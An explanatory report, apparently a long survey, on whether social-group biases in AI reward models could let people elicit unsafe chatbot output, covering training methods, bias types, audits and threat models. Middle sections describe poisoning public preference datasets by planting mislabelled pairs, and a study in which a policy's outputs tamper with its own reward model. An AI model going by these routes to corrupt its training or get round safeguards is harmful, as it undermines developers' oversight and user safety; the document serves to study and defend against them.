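# Whether group biases in reward models can be exploited to elicit unsafe model behaviour

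## Reward models, group bias and what would count as exploiting it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Companies use these numbers to train chatbots, and this training affects which requests the chatbots refuse.

Since early 2025, researchers have found that many openly available reward models score text differently depending on which social group it mentions or which dialect its writer uses. Most of this work treats the bias as a fairness problem, but it could also be a security problem. The same bias might make a chatbot more likely to give a dangerous or abusive answer when a prompt mentions a particular group or seems to come from a particular kind of person. Whether it does depends on how reward models produce their scores and how developers use them.

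### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which response a labeller preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) as the standard recipe. Its labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert also points out that "chosen" only means better than the alternative. Both responses can be wrong, and by the same logic both can be unsafe. Labellers often record how strongly they prefer a response, but developers usually keep only which response was preferred. In many projects, a language model now does some of the labelling.

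To build the reward model, developers take a language model that already follows instructions and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the text into one number. They then fit that number to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference between them. Equal scores give a 50% probability that people prefer A, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the chosen response, so it is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the other and 1.31 when it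 scores one point lower.

Two features of this formula matter for group bias. First, it uses only which response labellers preferred, not why. If they favoured a response for its accuracy, its caution or the people it happened to mention, all of these reasons are combined in a single score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) notes that preference data often mix helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty in this way. Second, predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every response to a given prompt changes none of them.

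### Where the score goes

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The procedure, from labelling to adjustment, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

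Since the reward model only stands in for human judgement, pushing hard on its score eventually favours responses that score well because of its mistakes. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The usual brake is a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that developers maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective, in which the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(reward/β). A response that the starting model almost never produces therefore needs a much higher reward than other responses to become common. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes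 how image generators can be trained by the same procedure, with the same kind of reward model and penalty.

Best-of-n sampling generates n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, with no further training. Lambert notes that related techniques are often used in the expensive tiers of chat products, where the reward model would be scoring responses to a customer's own prompt.

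Developers also use the reward model's score to filter training data. In rejection sampling, they generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, keep the best ones and train the model to imitate them. In Lambert's example with five prompts and four responses to each, taking the top response for every prompt keeps all five prompts in the training set, but taking the five highest scores overall drops one prompt, because its best response scored 0.6 and the cutoff was 0.7. If responses to one group's prompts tend to score lower, selecting the highest scores overall would leave fewer of that group's prompts in the training data, even where the responses were good.

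The remaining use is output filtering, in which a developer sets a threshold and withholds any finished response that scores below it. Lambert mentions filtering mainly for outcome reward models, a related type that predicts whether an answer is correct. A Bradley-Terry score is harder to filter with because it has no natural zero, and a threshold that suits one type of prompt may be wrong for another.

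Some developers do not train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) inverts the exact solution above, which gives the ideal policy for a reward, to find the reward that a policy implies. This implied reward is β times the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become since the start of training, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when two responses to it are compared. DPO puts the implied reward into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the policy directly on the pairs, widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Christian and colleagues observe that such methods capture equivalent preferences from the data without a separate reward model. A developer who uses DPO therefore has no such model to inspect, but an unbalanced set of pairs still affects the policy directly.

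As of 2026, training with a reward model is one part of a longer process in which developers also train heavily on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, and merge skills from several specialist models. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their full training methods, so outsiders rarely know how much a reward model contributed to any particular product.

### Three kinds of group-level bias

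A group-level bias is a systematic difference in score that depends on a social group and not on the quality or safety of the response. The term is used for at least three different things, and a test for one can miss the others.

**Bias by target group** concerns the people a request or response is about. Suppose someone asks for a toast to a retiring neighbour, and two responses are identical except that one mentions her years in the Baptist choir and the other her years in the Buddhist choir. A consistent gap between their scores is a bias by target group, and comparing texts that differ only in the group is a swap test. Christian and colleagues used a different method. They had each of ten open reward models score every item in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. They found that references to certain identity groups scored systematically low,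 both in this test and in longer answers.

**Bias by speaker group** concerns the person writing the prompt. For example, a pupil might ask how to simplify a fraction in Standard American English or in African American English and receive the same worked answer. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) compared how ten reward models scored such pairs on reasoning problems. Eight showed a statistically significant gap, though the gaps were small and their direction changed with the type of task. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) varied the dialect of both the prompt and the continuation, in different combinations, and reported a bias against African American Language.

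**Bias by rater group** is harder to see because it can occur in text that mentions no group, where a swap test would miss it. For example, the question of whether a town should spend its spare money on a library or a sports field has no correct answer, but a reward model may still rank the options as older residents would and not as younger ones would. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) converted the scores of seven reward models into distributions of opinion on survey questions and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the groups they matched best were largely the same.

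The Bradley-Terry formula compares responses to the same prompt, whereas Elle's 2026 comparison holds the answer fixed and changes the prompt's dialect. A policy also chooses only among responses to one prompt, so if a reward model took half a point off every response to a prompt in African American English, the deduction would cancel out of best-of-n sampling, DPO and the ideal RLHF solution. It would still affect pooled data selection and which outputs pass a fixed threshold. The dialect can change what the policy says only if it changes the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and Elle's comparison can't show whether it does because it scores only the correct answer. The low scores that Christian and colleagues found for identity terms don't have this problem, because there the group appears in the response itself.

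### Harmful in itself, or useful to an attacker

These biases can do harm even if nobody exploits them. A policy trained against a reward model that gives lower scores to text naming a group may learn not to mention the group, which is a form of erasure. Reward models may also prefer stereotypes. When Elle gave the seven models from the 2025 paper standard test questions with a stereotyped answer among the options, several tended to favour that answer, though the tendency varied between models. Some people may also get worse service. In the 2026 paper, Elle found that rewriting reasoning problems in African American English lowered language models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points, more than random typing errors or translation did.

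None of this makes a dangerous answer easier to get. For the exploitation claim, an output is unsafe if it supplies something the developer wants the model to refuse: usable instructions for violence or serious crime, abuse aimed at a person or group, or encouragement to self-harm. Clumsy or unfair answers to ordinary questions do not count, nor do needless refusals. Only some hateful content is unsafe in this sense. A page of abuse written on request is, while a stereotype that appears unprompted in a history essay is not, although it is harmful in itself.

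The direction of a group bias matters as much as its size, because an attacker needs a bias that shrinks the refusal margin, which is the reward for refusing a harmful request minus the reward for complying with it. A reward model that penalises any mention of a group will tend to widen that margin for requests for abuse about the group, since a compliant answer is likely to mention the group more than a short refusal would. Training could then leave the policy more guarded about that group than about others. That would be bad for members of the group who want help with everyday matters, and it wouldn't help someone looking for abuse about them.

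### The claim in three links

The claim that group bias can be exploited therefore has three parts, and all must hold for the same bias in the same direction.

1. The reward model is biased: its scores differ by group when quality and safety do not.
2. The bias reaches the policy: training or selection against those scores changes what the language model does.
3. The policy's protection then differs by group in a way that someone can use to obtain unsafe output.

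There is good evidence of bias in the scores of open reward models. Researchers mostly lack access to commercial ones. Christian and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major laboratory had yet released a reward model. Elle's 2026 study includes some from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, but none of those used to train the leading chatbots.

These papers are weakest on whether a reward model's biases carry over to the policy trained with it. Christian and colleagues call this a risk. Elle's 2026 paper states that the biases propagate into the deployed policy, but the study involved no model training, as its limitations section acknowledges. The 2025 paper argues that any two reward models with the same preference rankings will produce the same outcome in training. This is true for best-of-n sampling, which uses only the top-ranked response, but not for RLHF with a drift penalty, where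 the outcome also depends on the size of the differences in reward. A small bias may therefore leave a policy almost unchanged when a large one would not. Other stages of training can also weaken or undo the effect.

A statistically significant difference in protection between groups is not enough to show that attackers can exploit it. In an invented example, a chatbot complies with 2% of harmful requests in standard English and 10% in some dialect, so the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) is five times higher in the dialect. If attempts were independent, a persistent user would need about 35 tries in standard English for an even chance of success and 7 in the dialect. The bias saves the attacker effort, but harmful answers were already obtainable in standard English. A gap between 0% and 10% would be much more serious, because the attacker could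 get harmful answers only by using the dialect.

The kind of bias also matters. People can adopt a dialect or claim an identity and then ask for anything they like, so a weakness tied to the speaker could allow every category of harm. A weakness tied to the target mostly yields unsafe content about that target, though it could have wider effects if an incidental mention of the group weakened refusals on unrelated subjects. Bias by rater group gives an attacker nothing obvious to change in the prompt, but it could weaken safeguards on a whole topic if the raters whom the model matches did not regard that topic as harmful.

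Uneven refusals across groups in a finished chatbot do not by themselves show that a biased reward model caused them. They might come from the text the model was trained on before any preference training, or from a separate safety classifier, and in either case correcting the reward model would not help.

### Who could use it

**A user with ordinary access** can type prompts and read replies, but never sees a reward score and cannot change the model. They can vary the group they ask about, the way they write and the person they claim to be, and they can try again after a refusal. All three links have to hold for this user, unless the product applies best-of-n sampling or an output filter. In that case, the reward model acts directly on the user's request, and its bias could affect the reply without having entered the policy's training.

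Someone who holds the reward model's weights can score any text and look for places where the score is wrong. Christian and colleagues, for example, scored every item in vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000. Knowing where a reward model errs suggests where someone else's chatbot might be weak, but only if its developer used the same reward model or a closely related one, and it gives no control over that chatbot. Even similar reward models can differ. Christian and colleagues found marked differences between reward models with similar training, and in the Allen Institute's models Elle found that the average dialect gap changed sign between a version built on a base model and one built on the instruction-tuned version of that model. Someone who also holds the policy's weights can train the policy towards any reward, so they hardly need to exploit a group bias.

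**A contributor of training data** can create a bias instead of looking for one. Contributors include paid labellers, the firms that employ them, people who publish preference datasets, and in some products the users who click on the better of two replies. A contributor who consistently marked the compliant response as chosen when a certain group came up would write the error into the preference pairs. It could then pass into a reward model or, under DPO, directly into the policy. The obstacles are practical. One person supplies a small share of the pairs, and Lambert describes commercial data as arriving in weekly batches, with developers expecting to discard a good part of the early work for poor quality. Public datasets may be easier to corrupt. Lambert reports that teams without the budget for human labelling often use AI feedback or ready-made reward models, and that UltraFeedback was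 still arguably the best open dataset a year after the first successful models trained on it. An error in one popular dataset could therefore affect many models.

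## How group biases get into a reward model

A reward model can acquire a group bias without anyone introducing it deliberately. The bias can come from the preference pairs, the people who label them, the language model that developers build the reward model from, or the model that wrote the responses. Only some of these biases would make unsafe output easier to elicit.

### Group names as a cue for harm

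Many developers train reward models partly on harmlessness data, which are preference pairs meant to teach a chatbot what not to say. The best-known public example comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers tried to get harmful replies out of a chatbot and then picked the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic treated the less harmful response as the preferred one in training.

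People trying to provoke a chatbot often ask it for abuse about minorities. Suppose a hundred such prompts each get one response that declines in general terms and another that names the group and insults it, and the second response loses every time. A reward model can fit these pairs by giving low scores to insults or by giving low scores to the group's name, and the pairs favour neither solution. Only pairs in which a good response mentions the group would distinguish the two.

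Christian and colleagues suggest this is why identity terms scored so low in their 2025 audit. They call the explanation likely but did not test it against the training data. They also note that developers' poor documentation of their data makes it hard to trace a reward model's behaviour to any particular choice.

Hate-speech classifiers offer a precedent for group bias in reward models. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) examined a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall, and the classifier gave high toxicity scores to people who simply said they were gay. Adding 4,620 harmless passages containing terms over-represented in toxic comments modestly improved its accuracy on sentences about different groups, while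 adding the same number of random passages did not. This is good evidence that the imbalance caused the error.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) traced a related error to the labels. Annotators' toxicity ratings correlated with features of African American English, and classifiers trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive.

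Filtering with a biased classifier can strengthen the pattern. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that 4.1% of the outputs that a toxicity classifier flagged mentioned the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all outputs. When a language model was trained on text that had passed a toxicity filter, 30.2% of its flagged outputs mentioned the word. Perhaps the filter had removed much of the real toxicity, so false alarms made up a larger share of the flagged outputs.

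This precedent applies to reward models only in part. A classifier judges each comment alone, so it can use any name that appears mostly in toxic comments as a cue. A reward model compares responses to the same prompt, so a name in the prompt doesn't distinguish them on its own. The model will learn to penalise a name only if it appears more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones. If a name appears mainly in hostile prompts, the model can instead learn to prefer evasive responses whenever that name comes up.

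Published figures for the Anthropic data come close to testing the first possibility, but they measure toxicity rather than how often groups are named. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) found 779 harmful words in rejected responses and 616 in chosen ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that more toxic responses were more likely to be rejected, though the toxicity distributions for chosen and rejected responses overlapped heavily.

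There is better evidence for the second possibility. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) searched the dataset's prompts for 50 identity terms. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless portion, while "old", "young" and "American" appeared more often in the helpful portion. They then used DPO to train three small language models on the full dataset, and again on a version without the prompts that contained any of the 50 terms. They chose older models that had not already had extensive safety training. The table gives the share of test prompts that each model refused.

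| Model | Safe prompts, full data | Safe prompts, filtered data | Unsafe prompts, full data | Unsafe prompts, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Two of the three models refused fewer safe prompts after the filtering, as one would expect if the full data had taught them to treat identity terms as a sign of harm. But the filtering also shrank the training data, and Chehbouni and colleagues did not compare it with removing the same number of prompts at random, the kind of control that Dixon's team used. All three models also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the drop may have come from training on fewer examples of refusing.

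Their comparison between groups is more convincing, because it uses one model and prompts that differ only in the identity term. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Training on the helpful portion alone produced almost no refusals, so the harmlessness data must have taught the model to refuse, though associations from its earlier training may have influenced which groups' prompts it refused most.

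Extra caution about a group does not help an attacker, but another finding from the same audit is more worrying for safety. The researchers hand-labelled about 4,200 chosen responses from the harmless portion. The chatbot properly refused or explained the problem in only 11.8% of them. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot had failed to answer, for example by producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. A pair of harmful responses teaches a reward model to prefer mild abuse to severe abuse, but gives it no example of a refusal. If such pairs were concentrated on certain groups, the reward model would be poorly trained to prefer refusals to harmful responses about those groups. The audit gives these percentages only for the whole sample, so it cannot show whether this happens.

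### What the base model brings with it

The language model underneath a reward model learns associations from an enormous amount of text before any preference training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this learning survives preference training. They asked ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, to score one-word answers to 54 variations of a question about the best or worst thing ever. They compared two sets of words from psychology, "agency" words about individual achievement and "communion" words about relationships.

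When the question was about the best thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The preferences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized, with averages about four-tenths of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). On average, five of the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring words were about communion and none were about agency, while the Llama models' top ten included two or three agency words.

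The researchers then looked for the same split in the underlying language models. They found it in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma chat models gave to each word, and again in the versions that had only been through pretraining. They also calculated DPO's implied reward as if training had turned Gemma into Llama. Used directly, this measure gives huge values to junk words that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

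½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the probability that Gemma gives a word and q is the probability that Llama gives it. A word whose probability rises from 10% to 20% scores about 0.10, while one that rises from one in a billion to one in a million scores only about 0.000003, even though its probability has grown a thousandfold. By this measure, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

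The ten reward models may also differ because their developers trained them differently. To control for this, the researchers trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, using identical settings and preference data. The gap between the two was widest early in training and then narrowed. With one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the two close together, and that many pairs did not bring all three families close when the researchers added reward models built on Qwen. Two reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves more of the base model.

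These findings show that a preference for certain values can survive preference training. They don't measure bias towards social groups, but associations with religions or nationalities could plausibly survive too. Those associations might be even more persistent, because few preference pairs mention any one small group and so few could correct them. Reward models in the 2025 audit also tended to score common words higher, which could put the rarer names of small groups at a disadvantage.

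An inherited association could shift the refusal margin in either direction. If the pretraining text presents contempt for some group as normal, a reward model built on it might penalise abuse of that group too lightly. No published experiment has traced such an association from the pretraining text to a reward model's refusal margin.

### Who the raters are

Preference training gives a response one score even when raters disagree about it, so the score depends on each group's share of the labels. In an invented example, someone asks for cruel jokes about a small religious community, and raters compare a refusal with a compliant answer. Suppose 95% of the community's members prefer the refusal, but only 55% of everyone else does. If members supply 2% of the labels, the refusal wins 56% of the time, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly will score it 0.23 higher than the compliant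 answer. If members supply half the labels and both groups' preferences stay the same, the refusal wins 75% of the time and scores 1.10 higher.

This is the direction of bias that could help an attacker, and the way developers collect labels can make it worse. Bai's team dropped pairs where the rater expressed only the weakest available preference, then weighted the rest equally. A rater who found a response deeply threatening therefore counted no more than one who found it slightly distasteful. Bai's team also gave the crowdworkers no definition of harm, which according to Chehbouni's team was a deliberate choice to encourage variety. Some crowdworkers tested the chatbot with questions about alphabet soup, and others with questions about violent crimes.

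There is little direct evidence of how rater demographics change a reward model. Elle's 2025 comparison with survey answers cannot isolate the raters' effect, because a reward model's opinions could come from its base model as easily as from its raters. The best evidence that raters' unfamiliarity with a group can distort a trained model comes from older work on dialect. Sap and colleagues blamed annotators' insensitivity to dialect differences and proposed prompting them to consider the writer's dialect and race before rating a tweet.

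When one language model replaces a crowd of raters, its biases affect every pair of responses. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* found that in two datasets with AI labels, offensive and harmful words were more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, while the opposite was true in Anthropic's human-labelled data. The counts were small, and the datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the labeller may not be the reason.

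*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) describes reward models that output a mean and a variance, or a distribution over ten categories, instead of a single score. A wide spread can warn a developer that raters disagree, which an average score would hide.

### Biases that travel with good answers

Developers often have the policy write the responses that raters compare. If its better answers also share some irrelevant feature, raters who choose the better answers will also be choosing that feature. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. The model doesn't need to intend the effect, although the paper's title suggests scheming.

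The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a common phrase appeared in the prompt, about half its responses were good and contained a particular keyword, while the others were poor and lacked it. The model then wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best response (chosen) with the worst (rejected). In 41% of pairs only the chosen response had the keyword, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. With human raters the imbalance was similar, at 36% and 1.3%. When two texts were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time, so it was not favouring the keyword itself.

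The reward model trained on these pairs learned the opposite preference. On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the text with the keyword higher 76.9% of the time. The mean reward was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it, a gap that corresponds to a predicted preference of about 65% for the keyword. When the researchers trained the original policy against this reward model, the share of responses containing the keyword rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

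That policy started with a built-in link between the keyword and quality, so the result looks stronger than it would elsewhere. The researchers also used the biased preference data to train two other models without that link. The keyword's share rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. These much smaller increases are better evidence of what a biased reward model can do by itself.

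Hahm and colleagues repeated the procedure with nine biases other than the harmless keyword, including claims that one gender is superior. Selecting the highest-scoring of several responses amplified all nine. Three reward models built to resist irrelevant features did not solve the problem in the keyword experiment. With one, the keyword's share reached 100%. The other two limited it to 59% and 67%, but the policy's answers improved much less. Even independent reward models with no preference for the keyword selected answers containing it in best-of-n sampling, because those answers were better. Correcting a reward model's group bias may therefore not be enough if the policy's best answers carry the same bias.

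The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training. They created the link between bias and quality themselves, and when they made the two kinds of response about equally good, the keyword did not spread.

### Planting a bias on purpose

An attacker could aim for the same result by adding preference pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature is always preferred. *Alignment Tampering* tested quantity once, mixing such pairs into Anthropic's data at 0%, 3% and 5%. The keyword spread once the share reached 5%, about as much as with the fully biased dataset. In a dataset the size of Anthropic's, 5% would be roughly 8,000 pairs. But a keyword is easy to teach because nothing in the other 95% of the data contradicts it. Teaching a model to comply with harmful requests about a group might take more pairs, because every pair that rewards refusal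 would work against them.

Thousands of preference pairs added to a company's private data would be hard to hide, so a public dataset is a more realistic target. Developers have used Anthropic's public dataset to train more than 200 models. A few thousand more harmful responses would also not stand out in a harmlessness dataset where more than 40% of the chosen responses are already harmful.

### What an outsider can influence

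An ordinary chatbot user has almost no influence over the group biases in a reward model. Crowdworkers have more, because they choose which groups to mention in hostile prompts and which responses to prefer. But writing many hostile prompts about a group will probably make the chatbot more cautious about that group, so a crowdworker who wanted to weaken the chatbot's refusals would have to mislabel responses deliberately.

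People who publish preference data can affect more reward models, and so can people who release open language models, if other developers use those models to write the responses in their preference pairs. The base model is harder to influence, because its training text is so vast that one person's contribution has little effect. But it is easy to study, because developers of open reward models usually say which base model they used, so anyone can test it for associations that the reward model may have inherited.

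## Measuring group bias in reward models

Anyone with a copy of a reward model can give it a text and read the score. Researchers have used this access to look for group bias by scoring single words, adding statements of identity to responses, rewriting text in another dialect, comparing scores with the judgements of different groups of people, and comparing the scores of stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences. The results depend heavily on the method, so the same reward model can look fair in one test and biased in another.

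### Scoring every word

Christian and colleagues took their ten models from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. They scored every item in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever, so they didn't have to guess in advance which groups to look at.

The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer. One 2-billion-parameter model ranked slurs, profanities, words for violence and some words for minority groups lowest. The lowest-ranked entries in a related 3-billion-parameter model were mostly fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" came second to last out of about 128,000 entries, with a score of −11.3. The average score was −6.8, and the top entry, "freedom", scored 3.4.

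This alone is weak evidence of bias, because the name of almost any group is an odd answer to that question. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. The ranking was based on about 1.8 million choices by about 12,500 users among roughly 7,500 items. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a slightly reworded question. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking but 6,591st on average in the models' rankings.

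Several things besides racial bias could contribute to this very large gap. The website's users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a different question from the models. Human and model rankings also agreed only moderately overall, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.29, compared with 0.55 between pairs of models. "Human sexual activity" fell almost as far as "Black people", from 45th to 5,913th, so the models may penalise any topic that often comes up in harmful text. Showing that the models treat Black people worse than other racial groups would also require the ranks of comparable phrases for those groups.

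Another result helps to distinguish contempt for a group from avoidance of its name. The researchers searched for the short answers that one model scored lowest, and found a word for Jewish people among them both when the question was about the greatest thing ever and when it was about the worst. A reward model that had learned contempt for Jewish people should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question, so this one seems to have learned to penalise the mention itself. Non-committal answers such as "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both questions.

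Both patterns would tend to widen the refusal margin for requests for abusive text about a group. But real answers to harmful requests are sentences or pages long, and Christian and colleagues did not formally test whether their main findings hold for longer text. They also say it is unclear how these scores interact with the drift penalty when developers train a policy.

Christian and colleagues' data suggest a weakness in safety training that is unrelated to group bias. The models' rankings matched human rankings better among the 100 items people liked most (a correlation of 0.19) than among the 100 they liked least (0.08). Most models ranked "The Holocaust" substantially higher than people did, who ranked it last. They suspect that asking raters to pick the better response, and never the worse one, makes reward models less sensitive to differences between bad responses.

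### Adding a statement of identity

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, ran a swap test. They took an answer to a question, made two copies, and put a short first-person statement of gender or race in front of one or both. Their reward models read both copies together, in each order, and the order with the higher score showed which copy the model preferred. The researchers calculated two measures from these preferences, where p₁ and p₂ are the opening statements:

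winrate deviation = (share of answers for which the model prefers the copy with p₁ to the copy with p₂) − 0.5

accuracy deviation = (accuracy with p₁ before the better answer and p₂ before the worse one) − (accuracy with no statements)

An unbiased model has a winrate deviation of zero, and one that always prefers p₁ has a deviation of 0.5. Accuracy here means how often the model agrees with people about which of two different answers is better.

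The most detailed results come from a reward model the researchers built on Llama 2 7B and trained on a Reddit legal-advice forum, using upvotes as the preference labels. The table shows its preferences between copies of the same answer, with deviations converted to percentages.

| Statement on one copy | Statement on the other | How often the first copy won |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | None | 98.8% |
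| Man | None | 93.0% |
| Woman | Man | 90.5% |
| Black | None | 99.4% |
| White | None | 90.6% |
| Black | White | 79.4% |

Every statement scored higher than no statement. Much of the 98.8% figure therefore reflects a general preference for personal openings, which may be common in popular Reddit comments. The comparisons of woman with man and Black with white are better evidence of group bias.

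Even those figures show only how often a copy won, not by how much. A model that added a hundredth of a point to every answer from a woman would have a winrate of 100%, although such a small bonus would rarely change which of two different answers scored higher. Accuracy deviation is more informative because it changes only when the statements reverse the model's ranking of two answers. Without statements, the model agreed with the upvotes on 79% of pairs. Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points when the better answer came from a man and the worse one from a woman, and by 10 when the better answer came from a white person and the worse one from a Black person. On a human-resources forum, the same pairing of man and woman lowered a Llama 2 7B model's accuracy to 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

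The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit forums favoured women over men, and usually Black writers over white ones. Models trained on Anthropic's data, where a chatbot wrote the responses, preferred answers without any statement and tended to favour white writers over Black ones. The base models differed in their preferences before preference training but had similar ones afterwards, so Kumar and colleagues conclude that the preference data are the main source of the bias. This seems to conflict with the evidence that a base model's values can persist through training on hundreds of thousands of preference pairs. Both can be true if the Reddit data contain strong signals about how a comment opens but little information about the words used to test those values.

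Kumar and colleagues write that people can exploit biased reward models to bypass safety mechanisms, but they did not test this claim. They trained no policy and did not try to obtain unsafe output. Their statements appeared in the response, which a chatbot writes and a user does not control. Measuring bias by speaker group would require putting the statements in the prompt. The researchers say the statements do not resemble ordinary user input and describe them as a diagnostic tool.

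### Rewriting text in a dialect

Dialect can reveal a speaker's group even if the speaker never states it. *Rejected Dialects*, one of the larger audits of reward models, reported a bias against African American Language. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) compare earlier studies in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* and list this audit as covering 17 models with 2 to 20 billion parameters, all tested on synthetic data. Elle's 2026 study, which changed only the prompt's dialect, found a less consistent pattern.

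*Rejected Dialects* also changed the dialect of the continuation, which may explain the difference. A reward model could penalise dialect in an answer but score a question almost the same whatever its dialect. Chatbots usually answer in standard English, so a penalty on dialect in answers would mostly make them less likely to reply in a user's own dialect. An attacker could not infer from that penalty whether asking in the dialect weakens a refusal.

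Rewriting a sentence in a dialect changes its spelling, grammar and sometimes its length. The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested tended to score common words higher, so an unusual spelling might score lower because it is rare, not because the model associates it with a group of people. Speakers of the dialect would be worse off either way, but developers would need to correct a different problem in each case. Scores for single dialect words are also a poor substitute for scores of whole passages, because a single word lacks the context that makes its spelling look like dialect and not a mistake.

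### Whose judgements the scores match

The audits described so far change a text and test whether its score changes. Another approach, which suits bias by rater group, keeps the texts unchanged and compares their scores with the opinions of people from different groups.

For the 2025 comparison with survey answers, Elle turned a reward model's scores into a distribution of opinion with the formula

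share of an answer = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all the answers

Elle then measured how closely this distribution matched a group's real answers, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a perfect match). On the American survey questions, the average rank correlation between the models' orderings of the groups was 0.67, and Southerners and people with less formal education were matched best.

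This method has a weakness that could account for some of the similarity between models. Suppose one group splits 50–50 between two answers and another splits 80–20. A reward model that scores both answers equally matches the first group perfectly, at 1.0, and the second at 0.7. If it scored the second group's preferred answer three points higher, its distribution would be 95–5 and the matches would be 0.55 and 0.85. The result therefore depends on the gap between a model's scores as well as on which answer scores higher. Models with narrow ranges of scores would all match evenly divided groups best, whatever opinions they had learned.

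Elle also tried describing a person's group before each question, much as a user might claim an identity. This barely moved the models' opinions towards the group's, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.15, and most models matched the group better without the description. In tests on stereotypes, the descriptions made two of five models more likely to reward the stereotyped sentence and one less likely. So claiming an identity can change a reward model's scores, but the direction is hard to predict. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, and newer reward models may respond differently.

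Li and colleagues used real conversations instead of survey questions. Their source was PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from around the world talked to chatbots and rated the responses. For every pair of responses to the same prompt, the researchers checked whether the reward model ranked them in the same order as the participant had. Their measures were

agreement rate of a group = pairs ranked the same way by model and participant / all pairs from that group

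agreement gap = highest agreement rate of any group − lowest agreement rate of any group

The audit covered nine reward models and nine personal attributes. For seven of the attributes, the table gives the smallest and largest gaps across the models and the number of models in which agreement differed significantly between groups (p < 0.05).

| Attribute | Agreement gap, in percentage points | Models with a significant difference |
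|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 9 of 9 |
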